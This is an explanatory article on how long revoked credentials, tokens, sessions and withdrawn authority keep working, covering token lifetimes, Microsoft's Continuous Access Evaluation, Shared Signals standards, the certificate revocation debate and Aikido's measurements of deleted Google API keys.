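# How quickly revoked credentials and withdrawn authority stop working

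## What has to happen before a withdrawn permission stops working

Revocation is the act of declaring a credential or permission no longer valid before it would have expired. Owners revoke keys after a leak, employers withdraw the access of people who leave, and the organisations that vouch for websites revoke certificates after a theft or a mistake. Revocation often takes effect some time after it is declared. On Google's cloud, for instance, a program can identify itself with an API key, a string of characters sent with each request. An owner whose key has leaked can delete it in the web console, where it disappears from the list and a message appears stating that it no longer works. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) kept sending requests with deleted keys and found that some servers still accepted them, for nearly 23 minutes in the slowest trial. The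 console gave the owner no way to speed this up or to check when the key had stopped working.

That is about the simplest kind of withdrawal, because it involves one key, one company and an owner who has already decided to revoke the key. Withdrawing the access that comes with an ordinary office job involves much more.

### A work account and what hangs from it

Ines, a hypothetical employee, keeps the accounts at a mid-sized firm. The firm uses an identity provider for logins, a service that confirms to other services who a user is, as "Sign in with Google" does. In the morning Ines types her password and confirms the login on her phone. Her password is a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Her authority is what she may do once she is logged in, such as approving invoices up to a certain sum.

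An employer can withdraw a person's credential or their authority without withdrawing the other. If the finance director takes Ines off the list of approvers, she loses only the approval button, and her password still works. Resetting her password leaves her on the list, so anyone who can authenticate as Ines by some other means can still use her authority to approve.

Once Ines has logged in, the services she uses do not ask for her password at every click. Each keeps a session, a logged-in state that the service remembers. The digital identity *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a session as running from an authentication event to a termination event, bound by a secret in the user's software. In a browser that secret is usually a cookie, and Ines has more than one. Microsoft, whose product Entra ID is an identity provider for companies, says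 that a user who opens an application through it receives two session tokens, one from Entra ID and one from the application. The application then controls how long it keeps admitting the user, independently of Entra ID.

The programs on her phone and laptop mostly use other kinds of token. An access token is a short-lived credential that lets anyone holding it call a service; those from Entra ID last an hour by default. A refresh token lasts longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens without Ines having to sign in again. At each refresh, the identity provider can check whether she is still allowed access. Logging out does not necessarily end either kind of token. According to NIST's *Session Management*, both could remain valid long after the session is over and the user has left.

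Ines has also allowed a scheduling app to read her calendar. This is an app grant, a permission for an application to act on an account. Most app grants follow OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines this standard for giving a third-party application limited access with the owner's approval. The scheduling app uses its own tokens rather than her password, so it may keep its access after she changes the password.

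Her laptop holds a certificate, which is a signed statement, valid until a stated date, that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website, person or device. The office network admits the laptop because of this certificate. The certificate can't show that it has been revoked early, because the issuer signed it before the revocation. The network has to get that information from somewhere else.

Finally, last spring Ines created a key for the company's file store so that a script could fetch reports overnight. That key is a derived credential, one created with another credential, and it may keep working after the login she used to create it stops working. Her tokens and her session in the chat app are derived credentials too.

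### The five steps

Suppose the firm now wants Ines, or somebody who has stolen her login, to have no access at all. Someone has to notice a reason to remove access and decide to act on it. A person or program then has to issue the revocation, which has to reach every server that checks the credential. Any other credentials derived from that credential have to end as well.

The time it takes to notice a reason to withdraw a permission depends mostly on where the reason comes from. A firm that dismisses an employee creates the reason itself and knows the date. But nothing visible happens when an intruder copies a token, and the delay before anyone detects the intruder, which security firms call dwell time, can be long. Leaked keys can stay public for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that the working credentials it counted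 in public code had been there for a median of 784 days. Some of their owners may have noticed and done nothing, which would be a failure of the second step.

People are slower to revoke access when doing so could disrupt work. Locking an employee's account on a false alarm while she is closing the quarter stops the invoices. An old key with no clear owner is hard to revoke because nobody is sure what will break without it. Google's console lets owners restore deleted credentials, presumably because they sometimes regret deleting them.

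Issuing a revocation takes one click for a single key, but a work account requires several separate orders. Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user in Entra ID, revoke the user's refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. A firm that also runs an older directory on its own premises has to disable the user there and reset the password twice, as a precaution against an attack that reuses stolen password data while the change is still spreading. Some applications don't accept automatic instructions, and for these Microsoft suggests opening a ticket so that a person removes the user by hand. The first order may go out in a minute, while the last may not go out until the following week.

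The fourth step exists because large services run on many servers. These services commonly use eventual consistency, a design in which a change reaches the copies of a database gradually, so some servers act on old data for a time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for revoking OAuth tokens, states that invalidation takes place immediately, but it also allows for a delay in which "some servers know about the invalidation while others do not", which implementers should keep small. The revocation window is the time between revoking a credential and the last request that a server still accepts with it.

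When one company closes an account, services run by other companies are notified only if there is an arrangement to do so. Microsoft's automatic provisioning, which creates and removes user accounts in connected applications, typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. Under NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, an identity provider "should" notify connected services when it terminates an account. It must notify them if the two sides share a provisioning interface or if it terminated the account because of suspicious or fraudulent activity. A service that isn't notified can still close accounts that nobody uses. NIST gives the examples of 120 days without a login for an application that people normally open every week, and five years for one that they open once a year.

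Authority can also keep working in law after it is withdrawn. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority, which lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. Under Britain's *Powers of Attorney Act 1971*, someone who deals with an agent without knowing that the power was revoked can enforce the deal against the person who granted it.

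Designers leave the fifth step most open. When an application revokes a refresh token, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that the server also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, but only if it can revoke access tokens, which their standard encourages but does not require. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the application can then use it to get a new access token. In Microsoft 365, administrators can revoke access tokens early only in applications built to support Microsoft's continuous access evaluation feature. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook entry from the US cybersecurity agency, overstates this limit by telling administrators that they cannot revoke access tokens and must wait for them to expire.

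Ines's chat session is even harder to end. NIST notes that when the identity provider ends its own session, the user's sessions at connected services do not necessarily end. Microsoft says Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session token that an application has issued, and the application might never send the user back for a fresh check while that token is valid. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, covers nearly this case, a chat application whose users log in through their company's identity provider, and proposes a standard request for revoking tokens there. It was still only a draft as of February 2026.

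### A worked illustration

The following timeline and its durations are invented, except for the one-hour token lifetime. An intruder copies the tokens from Ines's laptop on a Monday morning.

| Step | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A colleague eventually asks Ines about an odd message | 9 days |
| Deciding | The security team reads the logs, and the finance director agrees to a lockout | 5 hours |
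| Issuing | An administrator disables the account and revokes the refresh tokens | 10 minutes |
| Reaching the servers | The last server of the identity provider receives the change | 2 minutes |
| Derived credentials end | The last access token, issued just before that, expires | 60 minutes |

The intruder has access for 9 days, 6 hours and 12 minutes, and about 97 per cent of that time passes before anyone notices. Making the last two steps instantaneous would shorten the access by 62 minutes, less than half of one per cent, while halving the time to notice would shorten it by four and a half days.

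A later step can also take the longest. Suppose instead that the firm dismisses Ines at a meeting it planned a week ago, and the administrator starts work as the meeting begins. Noticing and deciding then take no time. The last three rows still add up to 72 minutes, 60 of which are the life of the access token. Anyone who wants to shorten a withdrawal therefore needs to know which kind it is before choosing what to fix.

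The length of the delay is also sometimes a poor guide to harm. A holder who expects the cut-off can do a lot in a short time, and an automated attacker needs very little time. Leon mentions earlier research on Amazon's cloud in which deleted keys still worked for a few seconds, long enough to create new credentials. After that, the speed of the original revocation no longer matters much, because the attacker can use the new credentials instead.

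### Speed and completeness

How fast a withdrawal takes effect is separate from whether it reaches every path the holder has. An administrator might delete the key behind Ines's overnight script and see every server reject it within one second, but if Ines had made two keys, the other would still work. A withdrawal can also be slow but complete. In a firm where every path depends on a one-hour token, access can last up to an hour after the identity provider stops issuing new tokens, and then all of it ends.

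A little notation makes the relation clearer. For each path *i* by which a holder can get in, the time until it closes is

T(i) = notice + decide + issue(i) + reach(i) + derived(i)

The first two terms are often the same for all paths, while the other three differ. Residual access, meaning any access that still works after a withdrawal, ends only at the largest T(i). Smaller terms make a withdrawal faster, but its completeness depends on whether issue(i) ever happens for every *i*. If nobody issues a revocation for the second key, and nothing else shuts it off, it works until it expires, and many keys have no expiry date.

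It is easy to miss a path because different parties hold the records. A service's account for a user has a separate life cycle from the account at the identity provider, according to NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, and a service may link one such account to several outside identities. If Ines once connected her private email address to the chat app, disabling her work identity does not stop her from signing in with that address. Some applications also let users sign in without the identity provider. An offline laptop cannot receive a wipe command, so whoever has it keeps the files on it.

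The speed of a revocation is easier to test than its completeness. A researcher can measure speed with one key and a clock, but testing completeness requires a list of every access path, and the test will miss any path the list omits. Findings of "no access left" therefore deserve more caution than measured delays.

Different kinds of evidence cover different steps of revocation. Specifications set out what should happen at the fourth and fifth steps, and how much delay the designers accepted. Controlled tests of deleted cloud keys time the fourth step almost alone, because the tester chooses when to revoke and has nothing to notice or decide. Tests of password changes cover the fifth step, and how complete the revocation is, by checking which sessions and apps still have access. Internet-wide scans of certificates cover the third step, whether owners revoke certificates after a known flaw,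 and the fourth, whether software refuses revoked ones. Incident statistics are mostly about noticing. Audits, surveys and court records on departed employees start from a known leaving date, so they provide evidence about issuing revocations and about forgotten accounts. Only case reports can trace a withdrawal through all five steps, but each covers a single organisation and usually exists because something went wrong.

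## Theory and specifications: token lifetimes and when permissions are checked

How long a revoked credential keeps working depends mostly on when somebody last checks it against current records. A landlord makes one check, when deciding whether to hand over a door key, and after that the key opens the lock for anyone who has it. A monthly bus pass is also approved only once, but it expires, so an unwanted passenger can use it only until the end of the month. A shop's terminal usually checks a bank card with the bank before each payment, so the bank can refuse a card that it approved a minute earlier.

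Software uses all three designs: checking only at issue, issuing with an expiry date, and checking at every use. Logins through an identity provider can come close to the first. The provider vouches for a user at login, and the resulting session often lasts several days, during which the user may leave the organisation, according to *Shared Signals Working Group*, a page from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains several login standards. OAuth combines the other two designs. The identity provider checks a refresh token each time a program uses it, while the access token that the program gets in return is accepted until it expires.

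### How a service checks a token

Suppose that Ines's mail program asks the mail server for new messages. It sends an access token with the request, and in Entra ID that token is normally self-contained, meaning that the server can verify it without asking the issuer. The steps are these:

1. When Ines logs in, the identity provider writes a short text stating who she is, which service the token is for, what she may do there and when the token expires.
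2. The provider signs the text with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the provider can produce it.
3. The mail program stores the signed text and attaches it to every request.
4. The mail server verifies the signature with its copy of the public key, compares the expiry time with the clock and reads Ines's permissions from the text.

The identity provider is not involved after the second step. If an administrator disables Ines's account at 10:05, the provider's database changes, but a token issued at 10:00 still has the same text and valid signature, and the mail server checks only those. As the blog API Evangelist (2026) puts it, "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild". To refuse the token before it expires, the server must receive newer information through some other channel.

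Alternatively, a token can be just a random string. The mail server can't read anything from it, so it sends the string to the identity provider, which finds the matching record and replies whether the token is still valid and what it permits. Once the provider deletes the record, the next request fails. Every request requires this extra exchange. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the German security company ERNW, reports that Entra ID doesn't offer such lookups because Microsoft considers them too expensive at its scale.

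RFC 7009, the OAuth revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, lets an application tell the identity provider that it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has logged out or uninstalled the application. This ends a random-string token, but it may not end a self-contained one, because the mail server isn't notified of the request unless it has a separate arrangement with the provider, which the standard doesn't define.

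RFC 7009 also works poorly against token theft, which it wasn't designed to prevent. A revocation request must include the token, and the provider must confirm that it issued the token to the application making the request, so a security team without a copy of a stolen token can't use RFC 7009 to revoke it. The IETF draft on global revocation would fill this gap by letting a security tool name a user and have the provider revoke all of that user's tokens. Under RFC 7009, the provider also returns the same success code for a token that was already invalid, so the code doesn't prove that a working token has been revoked. ERNW found that Entra ID doesn't support RFC 7009. An earlier proposal would have let services download a public list of revoked tokens, but it expired without becoming a standard.

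### How long access can last

Let *L* be the lifetime of an access token, and let *d* be the propagation delay, the time until the last of the issuer's servers has learned of a revocation. Until then the holder may still find a server that issues a new token. The latest possible token therefore dates from time *d* and works for a further *L*:

last access ≤ d + L

This accounts for the last 62 minutes in the timeline of Ines's stolen tokens, and faster propagation could remove only two of them. With five-minute tokens and the same two-minute propagation delay, the bound is seven minutes, and the delay is more than a quarter of that.

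The average is lower than the bound. If the ages of the tokens in use are spread evenly between zero and *L*, the average token has *L*/2 left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Real ages are often uneven. If everybody in an office logs in at nine and an administrator disables an account at five past, that account's token has nearly the full hour left. An intruder who expects to lose access can also keep fetching new tokens to always have a recent one. The full bound is therefore the safer figure to use when planning for theft.

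Derived credentials make the bound longer. If a holder can use one credential to create a second one just before the first expires, and then use the second to create a third, the lifetimes add up:

last access ≤ d + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

If a one-hour token can start a twelve-hour session for an overnight job, and the job can create a download link that works for seven days, access can last seven days and thirteen hours after the revocation, plus the propagation delay, though probably nobody chose that total. If a credential can create another of its own kind without a new check of the account, there is no limit on how long access can last.

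The remedy is a rule that no credential may outlive the one that created it. The whole chain then ends within *d* + *L*₁, here one hour plus the delay. *A Community Authorization Service for Group Collaboration*, by Pearlman, Welch and colleagues, describes such a rule for "grids", networks through which research institutions share computers and data. On a grid, a user's long-term certificate signs a temporary one, which a program running elsewhere can use on the user's behalf. The computer that receives the temporary certificate verifies the entire chain and accepts the certificate only while every certificate in the chain is valid.

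This caps the lifetime, but it doesn't pass on an early revocation. The system Pearlman and colleagues designed had no way to revoke its temporary certificates. When an administrator removed a member, the server stopped issuing credentials to them, but credentials already issued kept working until they expired, usually within hours. The designers thought this was quick enough for most applications.

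### What shorter lifetimes cost

Shortening *L* tightens the bound, but programs then have to renew their tokens more often. A million tokens renewed once an hour produce about 278 renewals a second (1,000,000 / 3,600). Renewing them every five minutes raises this to about 3,333. If the service instead checks every request with the issuer, and each token is used once every ten seconds, the issuer has to answer 100,000 checks a second.

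A service can reduce that load by remembering each answer for a minute, but a revoked token may then work for up to a minute. In effect, the remembered answer is a token with a one-minute lifetime. Kerberos, a login system in which users regularly fetch temporary "tickets" from a central server, has no revocation and relies on short ticket lifetimes instead. In *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Williams (2010) similarly likened a Kerberos ticket to a signed answer from the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a way of asking a certificate authority about a single certificate. On this view, expiry dates and live checks differ mainly in the interval between checks.

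The rates above assume that renewals are spread evenly over time. If all million users logged in during the ten minutes before nine, their one-hour tokens would all expire in the ten minutes before ten, at almost 1,700 a second. To avoid such hourly spikes, Entra ID gives each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, 75 on average, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

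Shorter lifetimes also make every service depend more heavily on the issuer. If all services fail closed, meaning they refuse any credential whose status they cannot check, an outage of the checking service locks out everyone who needs a check during the outage. The following table calculates this effect for a million users, ignoring propagation delay and assuming evenly spread token ages.

| Time between checks | Checks per second | Longest access after revocation | Users locked out by the end of a five-minute outage |
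|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, one per ten seconds | 100,000 | None | All, within ten seconds |
| 5 minutes | 3,333 | 5 minutes | All |
| 1 hour | 278 | 1 hour | 8% |
| 28 hours | 10 | 28 hours | 0.3% |

The alternative is to fail open, which means accepting a credential when its status cannot be checked. Users then hardly notice an outage, but revoked credentials work again until it ends. Anyone who can block the messages between a service and its checker can cause this deliberately. According to another message in the thread *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, an unresponsive Kerberos server issues no tickets, whereas programs that couldn't reach an OCSP server mostly accepted the certificate anyway.

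The better choice depends on the setting. A hospital might rather let a dismissed nurse open patient records for another hour than lock every nurse out of them, while a bank might well make the opposite choice for large transfers.

### Rivest's argument against revocation lists

Cryptographers argued about the same choice for certificates in the late 1990s. A certificate often lasts a year or more, and the standard way to announce an early revocation was the certificate revocation list, a signed list of revoked but unexpired certificates that the certificate authority publishes at regular intervals. Anyone relying on a certificate downloads the latest list and checks whether the certificate is on it.

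In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest answered with a qualified yes. He argued that the party accepting a certificate should decide how recent the supporting evidence must be, because that party suffers if the decision is wrong. For example, an electronic badge reader at the door of a sensitive room may need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, which it can't get if the company issues its revocation list weekly.

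The simplest recent evidence, according to Rivest, is a newly issued certificate. The badge reader could require one issued within the last day, which an employee fired the day before would be unable to get. The person who wants to come in has to fetch the certificate, so the reader doesn't have to search for revocations. Rivest also suggested giving certificates two end dates. The issuer would guarantee the certificate until the first date and only expect it to be good until the second. Between the two dates, a careful acceptor could ask for a newer certificate.

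Rivest treated stolen keys separately, using something close to a live check. An owner who loses control of a key signs a "suicide note" declaring the key invalid. A network of registries collects these notes and issues "certificates of health" for keys with no adverse reports. Short lifetimes alone would not protect against stolen keys, since a thief may be able to use the key to request fresh certificates.

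McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, replied that some of these objections depend on the environment Rivest had in mind and are not inherent in revocation lists. They analysed three environments, found that lists were the most efficient method in some, and proposed a list-based mechanism called "revocation on demand". They also disputed who bears the risk. According to Li and Feigenbaum's *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, McDaniel and Rubin pointed to online shopping, where a customer has limited liability for a stolen card number while the merchant stands to lose its reputation.

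Li and Feigenbaum agreed with Rivest about risk, partly because only the party deciding whether to accept a certificate can enforce a recency requirement at that moment. On revocation lists, they were closer to McDaniel and Rubin. An internal web server that checks thousands of employees benefits from a single list covering them all, but a browser that visits a few shops would have to download a long list to use a few entries. They also noted that nobody can give all parties in a distributed system absolutely current information. Each system therefore needs a limit on how old the information may be, and that limit differs between a badge reader and a shop.

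Revocation lists can be shorter if the system limits how long anyone keeps a stored copy of a certificate. In *Windowed Key Revocation in Public Key Infrastructures*, McDaniel and Jamin (1998) proposed announcing each revocation only for a limited period, by the end of which nobody would still be relying on a stored copy.

Today's access tokens are close to Rivest's freshly issued certificates, except that the issuer normally sets a token's lifetime. Rivest wanted the accepting service to decide how recent the evidence must be.

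### Lifetimes that providers document

Access tokens from the big identity providers last about an hour. Okta's built-in authorization server fixes their lifetime at 60 minutes, and its refresh tokens last 90 days. Microsoft gives a default of one hour for Entra ID, the bottom of the randomised range above. Entra refresh tokens last 90 days, or 24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page, according to Revilla (2023), *How to extend the expiry of access token generated by Azure app registration*, an answer on Microsoft's question site. Each use replaces the refresh token with a new one.

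The 90-day and one-hour figures limit different things. The 90 days limit how long a refresh token works if nobody revokes it. A revoked refresh token fails the next time a program tries to use it, however many days it has left.

Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* allows organisations to change the lifetime of access tokens, but not of refresh or session tokens. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* allows its developers no exceptions to the one-hour default, because the ministry could not cut off someone holding a stolen eight-hour token until it expired.

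### Continuous Access Evaluation

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes too, and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". It instead built Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), in which services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, subscribe to events from Entra ID. When an administrator revokes Ines's refresh tokens, Entra ID sends an event to the mail service, which rejects her mail program's access token the next time the program presents it, even if most of the token's lifetime remains. The rejection includes a "claim challenge", which tells the program to stop using its stored token and go back to Entra ID, where Ines has to log in again.

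Microsoft lists five events that have this effect: deleting or disabling an account, changing or resetting a password, turning on multifactor authentication for a user, revoking all of a user's refresh tokens, and a finding by Microsoft's detection system that a user is at high risk. The company aims for nearly immediate enforcement but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured delays of seconds to several minutes. Rules about network location take effect at once because the service holds a copy of them and can check a request's origin itself.

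Changes to a user's permissions can be far slower to take effect. Microsoft says changes to group membership and access policies may take up to one day, although it has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. If Ines's permission to read certain files depends on a group, removing her from the group could work more slowly than disabling her account. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises also revoking the user's sessions, which forces a new login under the new rules. CAE does not protect guest accounts, which companies often give to outside contractors.

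With the faster channel in place, Microsoft lets CAE tokens live for up to 28 hours. It argues that fewer renewals make services more resilient, and the last column of the table above shows why. In *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, Graslie also defends the long token on security grounds, because a service can end it at any moment, whereas an ordinary one-hour token stays valid until the next renewal. ERNW objects that this argument holds only if every relevant event has a prompt effect.

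When access is withdrawn, an ordinary one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average. With a 28-hour token, access ends after 15 minutes if the event arrives at Microsoft's stated limit, and after 14 hours on average if it never arrives. The average delay is the same for both tokens when about one withdrawal in 55 fails to produce an effective event. If events normally arrive within a minute, the 28-hour token has the shorter average delay until about one in 29 fails. Graslie is therefore right if the channel is very reliable, but ERNW is right if even a modest share of withdrawals fail this way.

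Every withdrawal that isn't on the list of events counts as a failure in this sense. ERNW points out that the list doesn't include removing a role from a user, though the company did not test this case. The long lifetime is also less common than the documentation implies. Only seven of the 33 Microsoft services that ERNW found to support CAE issued tokens that lasted longer than usual. An administrator can bring those tokens back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

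The larger weakness is that few services support CAE. ERNW was able to inspect tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found the marker that shows CAE support in 33, about 4.5 per cent. These included Power BI and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for software teams. Wong (2025) of Microsoft explains that access to Azure DevOps could previously persist for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account. The services for managing cloud resources and for storing secret keys showed no support. The raw count exaggerates the gap somewhat, since mail, files and chat are among the 33 and probably account for much of an ordinary employee's work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), a commentary for administrators, notes that Microsoft added support for its Power Platform in August 2026, but still finds wide gaps more than four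 years after CAE's general release.

A service that supports CAE still accepts ordinary tokens, because programs can request either kind. An intruder with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token, unless the organisation has tied refresh tokens to particular devices. CAE events have no effect on that access token, so the bound is again *d* + *L*, where *L* is up to 90 minutes.

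### Shared Signals

CAE works mostly within Microsoft's own products, and ERNW found no public interface that would let another company's service join. The Shared Signals standards are meant to provide a channel between companies. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three of them in final form in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), on which CAE is based, defines events about sessions, and a third specification covers changes to accounts, such as a compromise.

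To get such events, a service (the receiver) opens a stream with an identity provider or other transmitter. The transmitter either pushes signed messages to the receiver or holds them until the receiver requests them. One message can refer to a single session, or to all sessions that match a given user and device. An identity provider could use such a message to notify Ines's chat application that it has revoked her session, so the application would not have to wait for its own session to expire.

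Adoption so far is patchy. The OpenID Foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the companies that have adopted the protocols. According to WorkOS, a vendor of login software, Okta offers a transmitter to customers on its current platform, and Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, merged transmitter support in May 2026. WorkOS describes Google's receiver for its office suite as still in closed beta. Devicebase's *Available in closed beta* (2025) records that Google announced the beta in September 2025, with session revocation as the example use.

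Li and Feigenbaum had pointed out long before that a revocation notice is negative information, so if it gets lost, the receiver goes on accepting the credential. A system that relies only on notices therefore fails open. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft that sets minimum features for compatible products, requires transmitters to send a test message when a receiver asks for one, so that the receiver can detect a stream that has stopped working. Expiry dates are still needed as a backstop because they take effect even if no messages arrive.

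### What specifications leave open

A product can meet a specification and still leave revoked access working. The interoperability draft describes three uses (revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with company policy), but a product has to support only one, so two compliant products might have no use in common. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group withdrew the draft for changes in September 2026, and the review has to start again.

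*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the session-revoked event as a signal that a session has been revoked. Receivers "can" use such signals to reduce access, but a customer who wants to know how fast a particular application ends the session has to ask its maker or test it.

Providers' documentation describes the deployed system more closely, but it can understate or overstate what the system does. Microsoft's main page on CAE names four supporting services, and ERNW found 29 more. But ERNW also saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens from services that support CAE, and found that the event for turning on multifactor authentication occurs only with an older per-user setting, not with the policy-based method Microsoft now recommends.

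The propagation delay *d* is the hardest quantity to get from documents. RFC 7009 gives no figure for it, and Microsoft says customers "might" observe a delay of 15 minutes but does not guarantee that as a maximum. Measuring *d* requires revoking a credential and continuing to send requests with it until the last server refuses.

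## Controlled tests: how long deleted cloud keys keep working

The security company Aikido published this kind of measurement for Google's API keys in May 2026. Leon and colleagues created a key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second with it until no request had succeeded for several minutes. They ran this test ten times over two days. Programs use an API key without first exchanging it for an access token, so the time from deletion to the last successful request is a fairly clean estimate of *d*, the propagation delay.

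### Ten deleted Google keys

The last successful request came nearly 8 minutes after deletion in the fastest trial and nearly 23 minutes after in the slowest, with a median of about 16 minutes. All the trial keys had access to Gemini, Google's AI model, but keys for Google Maps and the BigQuery database behaved the same way. Aikido made spot checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network problem.

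The share of requests that succeeded varied widely during the window instead of falling steadily. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*, a report for The Register, Johnson (2026) quotes Leon as having seen some minutes in which over 90% of requests worked and others in which fewer than 1% did. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a deleted key has stopped working, because the next request may reach a different server that still accepts it.

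A low success rate doesn't protect the owner much either. Suppose each request goes to a random server and has a 5% chance of succeeding. An attacker who sends four requests a second will have sent 60 after 15 seconds, and the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The first ten trials ran from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. For a second experiment of five trials, Aikido rented machines from Google in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia, deleted one key at a time and sent requests from all three places in parallel. In the first minute of the first trial, 82% of requests from the US machine succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% in Asia and about 49% in the other two regions. Leon had expected the opposite, that the deletion would take longer to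 register further from the US. Aikido could not explain the pattern from outside Google, partly because requests from a machine in Singapore do not necessarily go to servers in Singapore.

Ten trials are enough to show that the delay lasts minutes, but they are weaker evidence about the worst case. If all trials are alike, an eleventh would have a one in eleven chance of lasting longer than all of the first ten. A low request rate can also miss rare successes. Four requests a second for five minutes makes 1,200 requests. If one request in a thousand still worked at that point, the testers would have about a 70% chance of seeing a success before they stopped, and if one in ten thousand did, about 11%. Aikido kept its rate low out of consideration for Google's systems, and acknowledges that an attacker would have no reason to. Leon advises owners to treat a deletion as a 30-minute operation,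 which seems a sensible margin, though the data don't show that 30 minutes is always enough.

During that half hour, owners can watch Google's console for requests made with the deleted key. Once servers start refusing the key, the console is less helpful because it groups all refused requests made with any deleted key under one heading, "UNKNOWN". An investigator then can't tell an attacker's attempts from those of a forgotten program that still uses another old key.

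### Why the servers disagree

Aikido attributes the delay to eventual consistency, meaning that Google's servers rely on many copies of its records and a deletion doesn't reach all the copies at once. A deleted key can keep working until the last copy is updated, so one slow group of servers may still accept it long after most of the others have stopped.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sends customers' permission changes to a single region in the eastern United States, while separate systems in every region check requests, according to its *Global services*. AWS says it separates the two so that checks continue even when something else fails. This is the same trade-off between short revocation windows and resistance to outages, but within one company's network.

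AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns customers that changes to users and permissions are not always visible everywhere immediately, and advises them to verify that a change has spread before relying on it. A developer waiting for a new permission can simply try it until it works. Checking is harder for someone removing an intruder, who needs to know that the old permission has stopped working on every server.

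Eventual consistency explains why there is a delay but not how long it lasts. Aikido's results suggest that the copies may not update independently. If thousands of servers each picked up the deletion at a random moment, the share still accepting the key after one minute would be about the same in every trial. Instead, it ranged from 5% to 79%, which fits better with large groups of servers updating together, perhaps because they share a stored copy. Alternatively, Google may have kept sending the testers' requests to the same few servers.

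### Whether Google could make it faster

Aikido tested two other kinds of Google credential. Service account keys, which belong to accounts for programs rather than people, stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion. Gemini API keys in a newer format took about a minute. Leon argues that since both run at Google's scale, Google could also fix the older keys.

The comparison rules out the simplest defence of the delay, that a deletion needs 20 minutes to spread across a network as large as Google's, but it doesn't show that the delay would be easy to fix. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard API key ties a request to a project for billing and quotas but doesn't identify the caller, so Google's ordinary permission system can't check whether the caller may do what they ask. Another mechanism presumably tracks which standard keys are valid, and it may be slower and built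 into many services.

The 5-second figure may understate how long access lasts after a key is deleted. A program usually exchanges a service account key for an access token, and Leon doesn't state whether tokens obtained before the deletion kept working. If they did, a holder could get no new tokens after 5 seconds but could keep using the last one until it expired.

Google at first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Johnson gives the full label as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and quotes a comment that the delay was "working as intended". Leon understood Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. On 22 May 2026, the day after Johnson's report appeared, Google re-opened Aikido's report and gave it priority P0, which is normally reserved for the most urgent bugs.

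Google does not seem to have announced a fix between then and early December 2026, and Leon's post records no later change. Google did announce that, from 19 June, Gemini would stop accepting unrestricted API keys (those not limited to particular services). That reduces the number of leaked keys that can reach Gemini, but does not change how long a deleted key keeps working.

Aikido sells security products and so benefits from alarming findings, but that is little reason to doubt this one. Anyone with a Google account can repeat the test, and Google's first reply defended the delay rather than denying it.

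### What owners believe, and what minutes can cost

When an owner deletes a key, Google displays the message "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin gives Google's advice to delete a key first if it may have leaked, as one would cancel a credit card. Yankulin adds that the owner can restore the key within 30 days if the alarm was false, but doesn't mention any delay before the deletion takes effect. An owner who follows this advice could reasonably close the incident while the key still works.

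Johnson spoke to developers whose bills reached five figures within minutes of a key theft, as thieves ran Google's image and video models on their accounts. Google had recently introduced spending tiers that rise automatically. A jump in usage can raise the cap from $250 to $100,000 for someone who has been a customer for more than 30 days and has spent over $1,000 in total. Google refunded $154,000 to three developers whose cases The Register raised. These cases show how quickly thieves can run up charges with a stolen key, but not how much of the damage, if any, came after the owner deleted it.

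The delay also causes trouble when nobody has stolen a key. Some companies create a key for a single job and delete it afterward so that it doesn't exist for long. Leon points out that with Google's standard keys, such a company has to allow another 23 minutes before it can assume the key no longer works.

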